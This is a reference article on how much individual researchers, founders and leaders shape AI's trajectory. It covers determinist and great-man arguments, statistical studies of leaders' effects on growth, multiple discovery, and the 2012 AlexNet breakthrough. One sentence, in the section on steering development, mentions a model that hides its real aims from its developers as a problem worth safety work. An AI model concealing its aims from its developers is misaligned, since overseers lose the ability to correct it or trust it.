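# How much influence individuals and leaders have over the development of AI

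## What it means for one person to change the course of AI

Individual influence on artificial intelligence (AI) is how much single people and small groups determine the way the technology develops, as opposed to large forces such as cheaper computers and competition between firms and states. These people include researchers who found a method, founders and chief executives of AI companies, presidents and governors who made or refused to make rules, and advocates and employees who pressed companies to slow down. Scholars have argued since at least the nineteenth century over how much individuals shaped earlier technologies. With AI the question is also practical, because someone deciding whether to join a laboratory, sign an open letter or vote for a bill needs some idea of whether such acts change anything.

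The course of AI, or its *trajectory*, has four parts: its speed, its technical direction, who leads it, and how much safety work accompanies it. Different things drive each part, so a person may change one without changing the others. Speed depends heavily on money and computing power, which thousands of people supply. Who leads can depend on one export licence or one founder's decision to leave a firm. A ban on selling chips to a country might hold that country back without slowing the whole field, and a researcher might persuade colleagues to adopt a new method while the same companies remain in the lead.

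Suppose a woman on her way to work sees smoke coming from a shop and rings the fire brigade, which saves the building. Her *counterfactual influence* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if she had walked past. On a busy street at nine in the morning, somebody else would soon have rung, so her call brought the fire brigade about a minute sooner. She deserves thanks, but her *replaceability* was high, meaning that someone else would have done much the same thing soon after. On an empty street at four in the morning, the shop might have burned down without her call. An outcome's *contingency* is the degree to which it depended on choices or accidents that could have gone otherwise. If the shop survived only because the wind dropped, its survival was contingent even though nobody caused it.

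Even when an outcome could have been different, one person may not have been able to change it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because the electric power industry swayed consumers' choices decades ago. Kitchens could have turned out differently, but it doesn't follow that any single engineer or executive could have made that happen.

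### The case that the path is fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and that individual choices change little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend one of the strongest versions of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses, because physical limits and economic incentives leave only one path worth taking.

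Their argument starts from the premise that every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before people learned to grind lenses. This dependence only sets the earliest date at which an invention can appear. They cite multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently reach the same result at about the same time, as evidence that inventions do appear once they are possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. The sociologist Robert K. Merton held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that one-off discoveries are the ones that need explaining. Societies without contact also develop similar technologies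 and institutions. When Hernán Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, gridded cities, currency and tax officials, much as the Spanish did.

Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train a language model on the level of GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in 2023.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the technologies people have stopped are ones they could do without. Countries that gave up nuclear power still had coal, gas and dams, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many states built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They admit that human cloning looks like an exception, but say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible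 for only about a generation. Because AI promises quick gains in almost every line of work, they class it with nuclear weapons and conclude that people may be able to delay or regulate it but not give it up.

They concede a good deal by allowing for delay. Their evidence bears on *whether* a technology arrives, but a technology's course also includes how fast it develops and who leads. In their most striking example, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice for an almost identical design the same day. The patent office recorded Bell's filing fifth and Gray's thirty-ninth. The world would very probably have had the telephone on time without Bell, but the patent went to Bell, and who owned the invention was more open to accident than whether it existed. Their evidence also has a selection problem,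 because a list of things that people invented twice cannot include things that were possible for generations but that nobody made. The GPT-4 estimate is a single case with a gap of two years, which leaves ample room for individuals to matter if anything important can happen in that time.

The three writers founded Mechanize, a company with a stake in the answer. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI laboratories train their models, currently mostly to do software engineering, and its stated long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the hostile online reception to the company's launch, at which it spoke of "the full automation of the economy". The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look hard at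 the step from "this will happen" to "so we should hurry it along". Hurrying can bring the benefits sooner only if the people who hurry, including any engineers who take those jobs, can influence the speed of development.

Larger firms use similar language. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic. Barkett reads both as presenting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) as the next stage of history, with the writer's own firm at the centre of it. Barkett worries that such writing makes other futures hard to imagine without arguing against them. The study examines only the two essays, not their readers, so it cannot show whether the language discourages anyone.

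### Competition as the enforcer

People often ignore economic incentives, so some mechanism is needed to turn those incentives into a fixed path. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed one in his doctoral work and a 2015 article, and discussed it in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He was trying to settle a dispute between two generations of scholars. Older theorists such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul had written about technology almost as if it had a will. The social constructivists who came later studied how people had designed bicycles and aeroplanes, found dead ends and rival visions everywhere, and concluded that people choose how technology develops. Dafoe noticed that scholars tended to find choice when they studied particular decisions and regularities when they studied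 centuries. He argues that both findings can be right at their own scale, just as wind raises ripples on water while the moon moves the tide.

Dafoe's mechanism is selection. Any group may ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to become richer or better armed, the others have to copy it or lose resources to that group. Opponents of determinism have long said that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

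His test case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa government early in its rule gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms, and for roughly two centuries Japan kept a feudal order with the samurai on top. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from America with steamships and cannon, and promised to come back with more. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government determined to learn every industrial art the West had. The Japanese had made a real choice, and it lasted until a stronger power refused to tolerate it. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that they had so much time because the sea protected them, and that a people on the open steppe would have had much less. On this view, competition leaves room for choice but limits how long an unprofitable choice can last, and those more exposed to rivals have less time.

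Dafoe partly concedes a weakness in this account. Military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and much of its remaining force comes from governments adopting things because they expect a rival to. When a leader says that the country must race, it is hard to tell from outside whether the pressure is real or mostly a belief about rivals. The difference matters for individuals because they can sometimes change a belief through argument.

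Dafoe thinks the price of computing sets a window of time in which each AI breakthrough is likely to come. The main ideas for training neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting very many numerical connections) existed well before they were of much use, because computing cost too much. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so a breakthrough is unlikely to come very late. A discoverer can therefore shift the timing by no more than the length of the window.

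### A few people, a few moments

Thomas Carlyle thought the history of the world was at bottom the history of great men. S. C. Gilfillan, who studied invention, saw no sign that any important invention had required a particular individual's genius. Technology and Society's *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025) compares these views and mostly favors the view that individuals matter, though it gives teams a large share of the credit. Its leading example is Steve Jobs of Apple, who apparently could not write code but led the work on the Macintosh, the iPod and the iPhone. Few who worked with him would call him replaceable, but their opinion is weak evidence because none of them saw Apple attempt the same products without him.

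One reply to the Mechanize essay restated Carlyle's idea in statistical terms. On this view, influence follows a power law. A handful of people and moments account for most of the total, so histories that start out alike diverge rather than converge. The case for it rests on people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a satellite warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report, but it is hard to call him replaceable. However, Petrov's decision concerned the *use* of weapons that already existed and had no effect on how missiles developed, so his example doesn't show that individuals matter in the slow process of invention as they do in a crisis.

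Another rejoinder, *Human agency at stake*, by a contributor who signs as senyakk, accepts that a few people have outsized influence but argues that it comes from what they own and control, and much less from will or wisdom. This correction is useful because it separates the office from the person. A president who can forbid the sale of chips has a great deal of power, but that president's counterfactual influence depends on what the other candidate would have done with it.

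Dafoe is interested in long-run patterns, but he also believes that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people making the decisions. He gives this as a reason for joining DeepMind, where he could advise its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. His view deserves somewhat less weight because he works for the people whose importance he is estimating. It is still coherent, since someone can believe that the course of centuries is determined and also think that individuals can change what happens in a particular week.

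### Steering what is coming anyway

A middle view is that the technology will come but people can affect its order, timing and safeguards. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, argues this by analogy with the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern its colonies for ever, but America left quickly, Canada and Australia slowly and peacefully, and India with millions displaced and hundreds of thousands dead. Those differences still matter today. By the same reasoning, people who speed up AI leave everyone else less time to prepare, and cannot claim to be "innocent agents of gravity". The reply also accepts that delay can do harm, and expects resistance to self-driving cars to lead to deaths. *Human agency at stake* similarly argues, from the left, that automation is inevitable but that people can influence where and how fast it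 is deployed, and for whose benefit.

Dafoe uses the seatbelt as an example of steering. A seatbelt needs no engine, so someone could have had it ready before the car, but drivers waited decades for it. The delay counts against the claim that inventions follow quickly once they are possible. They may follow quickly when they are profitable, while safety measures lag behind. Deliberately changing the order so that the safeguard comes first is called differential technological development, and Dafoe acknowledges that it is hard. A person has to identify two workable paths, foresee where each leads, and then direct their effort where others are not already working.

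In the best-known attempt to change the course of AI, researchers motivated by safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe guesses that without their work, the market might have produced the technique about two years later, because an assistant that disregards instructions is a poor product. Wiblin points out that the technique made models commercially useful, so work meant to make AI safer may also have sped up its development. Dafoe advises concentrating on problems that the market would not solve in time, such as a model that hides its real aims from its developers.

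### What would tell these views apart

Almost any story can fit all three positions after the fact, so they are of little use unless they predict different observations. A historian can check some of the points on which they differ.

| What to look for | If the path is fixed | If a few people decide | If it is coming but steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals at the time | Others were close to the same step | Nobody was close, or those who were would have chosen otherwise | Others were close to the technology, but not to the safeguard |
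| After the person leaves or the decision falls | Development returns to its old course | The gap keeps widening | Speed recovers, but a law, a leader or a safety practice remains |
| A different person in the same office | Much the same policy | A different policy | The same general aim on different terms |
| Parts of the trajectory that moved | Dates and names, briefly | Speed and technical direction, lastingly | Timing, leadership or safety work |

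A delay is the hardest result to interpret. If a decision holds a technology back by two years and nothing else changes, the delay is only weak evidence against determinism. If a legislature passes a safety law in those two years, or a different company takes the lead and keeps it, the same delay is evidence that the decision steered the technology's development. Judging a delay therefore requires knowing both how long it lasted and what people did with the time. Documents written before the outcome was known are better evidence than later recollections, because people who took part in a success tend to remember it as depending on them, and people who took part in a failure often remember it as inevitable.

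## How the influence of individuals is measured

Counterfactual influence is hard to measure because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Historians can study what a president did, but they have no record of what the losing candidate would have done in office. Researchers therefore estimate what would have happened from other evidence, such as countries that lost a leader to a heart attack, shuffled lists of mayors, or rival teams that were close to the same invention. Most of this research concerns economies, companies and biology. For AI, it gives a rough idea of how much difference people in comparable positions usually make, and of how easily an observer can mistake luck for influence.

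### Leaders who died in office

Researchers can estimate a national leader's influence by comparing economic growth before and after the leader leaves office, but a bad economy often brings leaders down, so slow growth may be the cause of the change rather than its result. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem with a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor almost at random. They studied leaders who died in office from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes, because the timing of these deaths is unrelated to the economy. Of the 1,108 national leaders they traced in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because economic trouble may lead to assassination. They also excluded leaders without usable growth data and a few who died too soon after a predecessor's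 death, which left 57.

"Do Leaders Matter?", a 2005 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, examines economic growth around the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. For each death, it compares average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. It then tests whether the changes were larger than each country's ordinary ups and downs would produce. If yearly growth has a variance of σ² and leaders make no difference, the gap between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. Around the 57 deaths, the variance was 31% larger than that. The old leader and the new one contribute equally to the excess, so the variance due to one leader is 0.31 × σ²/5. With σ at about 6 percentage points, that variance is roughly 2.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage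 points. A leader one standard deviation above the average, or better than about five leaders in six, therefore raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after he died in 1976. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. These are among the most dramatic cases. The average change across all 57 deaths was close to zero, because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others. Jones said in Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2007) that he had expected leaders to affect particular policies, and was surprised that they affected something as large as a national economy.

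The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. Jones and Olken detected no change in growth after the deaths of democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strong where there were no political parties and absent where there were. By analogy, a founder who controls a company's votes should have more influence on it than a chief executive whom the board can dismiss, though the study has no data on companies.

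A sudden death also disrupts a government, whoever takes over, and this disruption might be mistaken for the effect of a leader. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, raise this objection and cite later work in which growth fell by 0.2 percentage points a year over the five years after an unexpected change of leader. Random changes would probably not lower growth on average unless the disruption itself did harm. Jones and Olken had already partly answered this objection. Their results mostly held when they left out one and then two further years after each death. They also repeated the test with false dates, five or six years before each death, and found nothing unusual.

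Another difficulty is that Jones and Olken measured only the difference between a leader and the person who actually came next. If a dead autocrat's deputy carries on with the same policies, growth stays the same and the test shows no effect, even if those policies ruined the economy.

### Telling leadership from luck

Deaths in office are rare, and when mayors or company bosses die, the cause is often hard to find. Berry and Fowler therefore wanted a test that needs only a list of who served when. Researchers had usually calculated how much of the variation in an outcome lines up with changes of leader. When Berry and Fowler tried this on the mayors of large American cities, the mayors appeared to account for 61% of the variation in employment growth. They then assigned the mayors to random periods, where any real effect of a mayor should disappear, and still got 61%. Some cities grow and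 others decline for decades, so almost any division of the years will seem to explain much of the variation.

They turned this embarrassment into a method:

1. Give each leader the average outcome for his or her own years in office. Calculate r², the share of all the variation that these averages account for.
2. Shuffle the leaders within each country, city or company, keeping each person's term in one piece and at its real length.
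3. Calculate r² again with the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often a shuffle gives a higher r² than the real history. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 do, chance is a poor explanation for the real result.

To see why the shuffling works, suppose a country's growth is 5%, 5% and 1% in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. Each leader's average matches growth in every year of their term, so r² is 1. If B is instead placed first, B's average is 5%, A's is 3% (from years of 5% and 1%), and r² drops to 0.25. The real order fits better, as it would if A and B affected growth differently. Two possible orders are too few to rule out chance, so Berry and Fowler pooled hundreds of leaders. They also needed terms of different lengths, because swapping two leaders who each served four years groups the years in the same way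 and leaves r² unchanged.

| Office | Outcomes with evidence of leader effects | Outcomes without it |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders, 1876–2010 | Growth, in countries that changed regime and, less certainly, in autocracies | Growth in lasting democracies |
| US governors | State revenue, federal aid, property crime | Income, employment |
| Mayors of large US cities | None | Income, employment, public jobs and pay, crime |
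| Chief executives of nearly 600 large US companies | Cash holdings | Eight others, including investment and return on assets |

For national leaders as a whole, Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in economic growth within countries. By this estimate, a leader one standard deviation above average raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, almost the same effect that Jones and Olken found by studying 57 leaders' deaths. Because the two methods are so different, their close agreement is the best reason to believe either result. Berry and Fowler's estimates for governors barely changed when they removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans, so the individual governor mattered as well as the party.

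The result for chief executives is more surprising, since only one of nine outcomes passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result 37% of the time even if chief executives made no difference. Berry and Fowler suggest that chief executives may not matter much, or that companies may hire and reward them so similarly that they perform about equally well. If the second explanation is right, a company could still do disastrously under a randomly chosen person.

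Neither explanation settles much about AI companies. The nine outcomes are items from company accounts, and none of them records which technology a company chose to develop. Berry and Fowler also assumed that leaders affect outcomes only while they are in office. If a chief executive founds a research laboratory that succeeds ten years later under a successor, their method credits the success entirely to the successor. Pooling companies is also a problem, because if a handful of people account for most of the influence, as the power-law view holds, their effect could be undetectable among six hundred ordinary companies.

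The method can also show an effect where leaders have none. If boards wrongly believe that leaders matter and sack them after bad years, changes of leader will line up with outcomes that the leaders didn't cause. Berry and Fowler simulated this with actual dismissal rates and found that it rarely raised the false positive rate much above the expected 5%.

### Judging one person's record

The statistics are much weaker for a particular leader, which is usually what people want to know about. Berry and Fowler studied Bill Belichick, an American football coach who won six championships with the New England Patriots, by simulating 10,000 leagues in which coaches made no difference. A coach matched Belichick's record over 17 seasons in only five of them. They compared him with the luckiest coach in each simulated league, rather than a typical one, because fans had picked him out after he succeeded.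 The same caution applies to founders whom journalists write about because their companies did well. Belichick's record stood out over 17 seasons, but when Berry and Fowler used only the first four seasons of each career, they could not distinguish any coach in the league's history from a lucky one.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank working paper, estimated the contribution of about 650 national leaders who had each served at least three years. They could distinguish only about 45 of them, or 7%, from a leader with no effect. They adapted a technique that economists use to rate schoolteachers from their pupils' test scores:

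estimated effect = ψ × (growth under this leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)

Both growth figures are averages, after subtracting the region's average growth in the same years. The weight γ determines how much of the country's growth under other leaders to treat as a lasting feature of the country. The weight ψ, which lies between 0 and 1, pulls the estimate towards zero. It is small when growth is erratic or the leader's term is short, because a good average may then be luck.

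Tests of the technique used simulated histories in which each leader's true effect was known. Crediting leaders with average growth during their time in office, as voters and newspapers do, produced a typical error of 3.2 percentage points. Ignoring the growth record and assuming that every leader was the same produced an error of only 1.5 points. The best method reduced the error only to 1.3 points.

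Among the 45 leaders, Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect. General Raoul Cédras had the most significant negative effect. He overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president, which brought on foreign sanctions that crippled the economy. Autocrats are no more likely than democrats to appear among the 45. Autocrats vary more in quality, but growth in their countries is so erratic that it hides the difference.

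The set of leaders with statistically significant effects often changes when Easterly and Pennings use other sources of growth data, so the finding that there are few such leaders is more reliable than the list of names. The other 605 leaders may still have had influence that growth figures cannot reveal. AI companies provide even less data, because most have had very few chief executives over a short period. No statistical test can separate a founder's effect from the company's if no one else has ever led it.

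### Scientists and their fields

Unexpected deaths can be used to study the influence of researchers as well as presidents. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The title plays on the physicist Max Planck's remark that new theories win because their opponents eventually die.

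The researchers took each paper that a star scientist's laboratory had published in the five years before the star died, and used software to find other papers on the same narrow topic based on their keywords, titles and abstracts. This produced 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields around similar papers, from the same journals and years, whose senior authors were stars who had not died. They then compared how publishing changed in the two groups after each death. Economists call this design difference-in-differences, and it removes the effect of trends that both groups share.

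After a star died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In an earlier working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. Many of the newcomers had worked in other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they hesitated to challenge a leading figure in the star's own field, not because the stars blocked rivals by controlling grants or journals. In some close-knit fields, the star's surviving colleagues seem to have kept outsiders away even after the death.

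Influence of this kind is easy to overlook because it consists of work that other people never attempted. A leading scientist may set a field's direction without speeding it up, and may even slow it down. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, since biomedical research is mostly done by small, fairly independent groups. They contrast it with particle physics, where expensive equipment forces researchers into a few enormous teams. Much of the work on frontier models looks more like particle physics in this respect.

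The study also cannot show what a field would have been like if its star had taken up something else at 25. The typical star died at about 61, when the field was already built and students were already trained, so the study shows only what happens when such a person leaves.

### Rivals and multiple discovery

To judge what would have happened without a particular person, historians usually look at rivals. Ogburn and Thomas compiled 148 cases of multiple discovery in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. According to the writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five men with a claim to the steamboat and at least six with a claim to the electric railway. Clancy's *How common is independent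 discovery?* adds the light bulb, which had claimants in the United States, Britain and Russia.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Robert K. Merton treats discoveries as virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The second condition leaves some room for individual influence, because a persuasive person can draw attention to a problem or away from it. In a 1961 paper, Merton also suggested that a scientific genius does alone what several lesser scientists would otherwise have done between them.

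Later critics attacked the 1922 list of duplicates for being vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Five men may have built steamboats, but perhaps only some of those boats could carry paying passengers up a river. The invention looks inevitable if "steamboat" means any vessel with an engine, but it may have had only one inventor if the word means a particular working design. Arguments over who else was close to the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks raise the same problem. Anyone using rivals as evidence also needs to know how far behind they were, which a list of duplicates doesn't include.

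The following calculation, made for this reference, shows how the number of rivals affects the delay. Suppose *n* equally good teams are working separately on a problem, and each has a constant discovery rate of *h* per year. With *h* = 0.25, a team working alone would need four years on average. Several teams together have a combined rate of *nh*, so the first success comes after 1/(*nh*) years on average. If one team had never started, the wait would have been 1/((*n*−1)*h*). The difference between the two is the average delay from removing one team beforehand:

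1/((*n*−1)*h*) − 1/(*nh*) = 1/(*n*(*n*−1)*h*)

A historian who already knows which team won also knows that the other *n*−1 teams had not succeeded by the day of the discovery. If each team succeeds at a constant rate *h*, their past efforts bring them no closer. Without the winner, one of them would have made the discovery 1/((*n*−1)*h*) years later on average.

| Number of teams (*h* = 0.25) | Average delay if one team never starts | Average further wait if the winner had failed |
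|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 8 months | 2 years |
| 5 | 0.2 years (about 10 weeks) | 1 year |
| 10 | 16 days | 5 months |

The two columns differ because each of the *n* teams in the race has only a 1/*n* chance of winning, and a team's absence would have delayed the result only if that team would have won. With five teams, a one-in-five chance of saving a year is worth 0.2 years. A researcher deciding whether to join one of the teams should use the smaller number, while a biographer of the winner can fairly use the larger one. Much disagreement about replaceability comes from confusing the two numbers.

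Merton's genius can be modeled as a team with a rate of 1, equal to four ordinary teams combined, competing against four ordinary teams. Removing the genius beforehand delays the discovery by half a year on average, instead of 0.2 years. But if the genius competes and wins, the others would still have needed only another year on average, because that wait depends on their rates alone.

Real teams often break these assumptions. They read each other's papers, so removing one team may slow the rest. Their rates rise as computing gets cheaper, which shortens every delay. If they share a blind spot, ten teams are hardly better than one. Once the winner publishes, the others usually stop or copy, so researchers can only guess how long they would have needed.

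### One event at a time

When a decision has no rivals to count and no long series of similar cases, but affects a company with traded shares, an *event study* can estimate what investors thought the decision was worth. The analyst uses a period before the news to estimate how the share price normally moves with the market, then subtracts that normal movement from the actual movement when the news came out. The difference is called the abnormal return.

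A company worth $100 billion might, for example, have shares that usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls by 1% on the day the company's founder dies and the shares fall by 6%, the market accounts for 1.5 points of the fall. The abnormal return is the remaining −4.5%, or a loss of $4.5 billion. If the shares' daily returns usually differ from what the market's move predicts by about 2 points, a gap of 4.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. In one test borrowed from this branch of finance, Jones and Olken ranked the change in growth after each leader's death among all the other changes in that country's record, and checked whether the changes after deaths were at the extremes unusually often.

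The $4.5 billion is investors' estimate of the gap between the founder and the successor they expect, so it already accounts for how replaceable the founder is. But investors can be wrong. They may also have expected the news, so that part of its effect was in the price before the period studied, and other news may have affected the price on the same day. The main limitation is that the figure measures only money for shareholders. A chief executive who holds back a dangerous product may lower the share price and still change the course of the technology. Nvidia's share price has the same limitation as a measure of influence.

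*Process tracing* involves listing the rival explanations of a single event, working out what evidence each should have left behind, and looking for that evidence. Suppose a company delays a product a week after two hundred employees sign a letter against it. The letter may have persuaded the chief executive, or engineers may have already found a fault. An email proving that she ordered the delay before anyone had drafted the letter would rule out the first explanation. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass it to survive. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very hard to account for unless the explanation were true, such as private minutes in which the executives discuss only the letter.

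Most evidence lies in between, and its strength depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other. If such minutes would turn up 40% of the time when the letter caused the delay and 10% of the time when the fault did, finding them multiplies the odds in favour of the letter by four. An investigator who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the letter a probability of about 80%. Nobody knows these percentages exactly, but writing them down forces people to admit how surprised they would have been by the opposite evidence.

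Process tracing depends on records, and powerful people often decide which records survive. Executives who expect lawsuits write careful minutes, and they may prefer to attribute a product delay to a principled letter rather than to an embarrassing fault. The method is also better at explaining why somebody made a decision than at showing what would have happened without it. Even if the letter caused the delay, the engineers might have found the fault a week later and delayed the product anyway.

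### Dividing the credit

Individuals' shares of counterfactual influence need not add up to one whole. Patent law, by contrast, tends to award all the rights to one claimant. In an article that (Roughly) Daily (2025) reposted, Brian Potter describes how Western Union, which owned the rights to Elisha Gray's telephone, fought Alexander Graham Bell's company at a cost of millions of dollars until Bell's side won in 1879.

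The counterfactual influences of the people involved in a project do not always add up to 100%. If two people must both agree before a project can go ahead, removing either one stops it, so each has an influence of 100% and the total is 200%. If either person could have done the whole job alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero and the total is zero, even though the project would not exist without at least one of them.

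The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares always add up to the whole. In his method, people arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for what their arrival adds. A person's share, called the *Shapley value*, is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival. With two people, the second to arrive adds the whole result if both are needed, and the first adds it if either is enough. Each person comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley value is 50% each in both cases.

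A third case is closer to how people start companies. The company needs its founder and money from at least one of two willing investors.

| Who is needed | Counterfactual influence | Total | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 100% each | 200% | 50% each |
| Either A or B | 0% each | 0% | 50% each |
| The founder, and either investor | Founder 100%, investors 0% each | 100% | Founder 67%, investors 17% each |

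The founder's 67% comes from counting the orders in which the three people can arrive. There are six, and in four of them the founder arrives after at least one investor and so completes the company. Each investor completes it in only one.

The Shapley value is a fair way to divide a reward, but it is the same in the first two rows, even though either person could have stopped the project by refusing in the first row and neither could have done so alone in the second. Somebody deciding whether to refuse needs the counterfactual figure and a good guess about what the other person will do, because if both people in the second row assume the other will do the job, it doesn't get done.

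## Researchers: the 2012 neural network breakthrough

Most histories date the present AI boom to October 2012. That month, Alex Krizhevsky presented a neural network that he had built at the University of Toronto with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. The network, now known as AlexNet, had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This breakthrough is a good case for studying whether researchers are replaceable, because rival teams' dated papers and contest results show how close they were to a similar result.

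### The contest and the winning network

The contest used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, and then tested the programs on new images. A program had five guesses for each image and failed if none was right. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that sharing the same training images and test let researchers compare methods directly on a larger scale than ever before.

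The best entry failed on 28.2% of images in 2010 and on 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet failed on 16.4%, while the runner-up failed on about 26%. AlexNet was the only deep learning entry that year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and nobody had entered one in the previous two years. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), also lists a version of AlexNet that had trained on extra ImageNet pictures and failed on 15.3%. Writers who credit AlexNet with 85% accuracy are citing that version's result.

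A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which takes a weighted average of its inputs and passes on a result. The weights start out random. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the network's output, calculating how changing each weight would affect the error and adjusting the weight slightly to reduce that error. A *deep* network has several layers of units, so later layers can build on patterns detected by earlier ones. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which scans the whole image with the same small set of weights, so it doesn't have to learn what a cat's ear looks like separately for each part of the image.

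Yann LeCun used convolutional networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* finds few differences between his designs and AlexNet apart from size. The network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights.

Training a network that large takes a vast number of small calculations, many of which can run at the same time. An ordinary processor does most of its work in sequence, but a graphics processor, which Nvidia sold mainly to video game players, has hundreds of small units working in parallel. Krizhevsky and Sutskever used two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 512 units each. Understanding AI puts the speedup at hundreds of times, while a Swiss team that tested similar networks on the same generation of cards measured 10 to 60 times.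 Even at 60 times, a week of training on the cards would take more than a year on an ordinary processor.

### Who else was close

The Swiss team had a convolutional network running on graphics processors 21 months before Krizhevsky's presentation. Dan Cireşan built it at the IDSIA laboratory with Jürgen Schmidhuber and others, and it later became known as DanNet. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes training it on a desktop computer with four graphics cards, two of them GTX 580s. The network achieved the best published results on three standard tests.

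In August 2011 DanNet won a contest to recognise traffic signs. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber gives DanNet's error rate as 0.56%, half that of the human test subjects and a third that of the closest rival network, from LeCun's group. He concedes that traffic signs are a very restricted subject and that children are still much better at recognising things in general.

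On a page of his own website titled *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021) counts four contest wins for DanNet between May 2011 and September 2012, the last for detecting signs of breast cancer in images of tissue. He calls AlexNet "similar" to DanNet and says that the techniques it added were helpful but unnecessary. Schmidhuber has a long-running dispute with Hinton and others over credit, so his view of the similarity calls for some caution. It is much easier to establish that DanNet came first, because his team published at the time. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012), a further report, came out in February 2012, and the team presented the work at the leading computer vision conference in July.

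Researchers had begun using graphics processors even earlier. Schmidhuber's page cites a team that used one to speed up a neural network twentyfold in 2004, and another that sped up a small convolutional network fourfold in 2006. Understanding AI argues that AlexNet would have been impossible without CUDA, the software Nvidia released in late 2006 to let programmers use its cards for purposes other than graphics. The 2004 result suggests this claim is too strong. CUDA made such work much easier, though Cireşan still found tuning the code by hand slow and error-prone.

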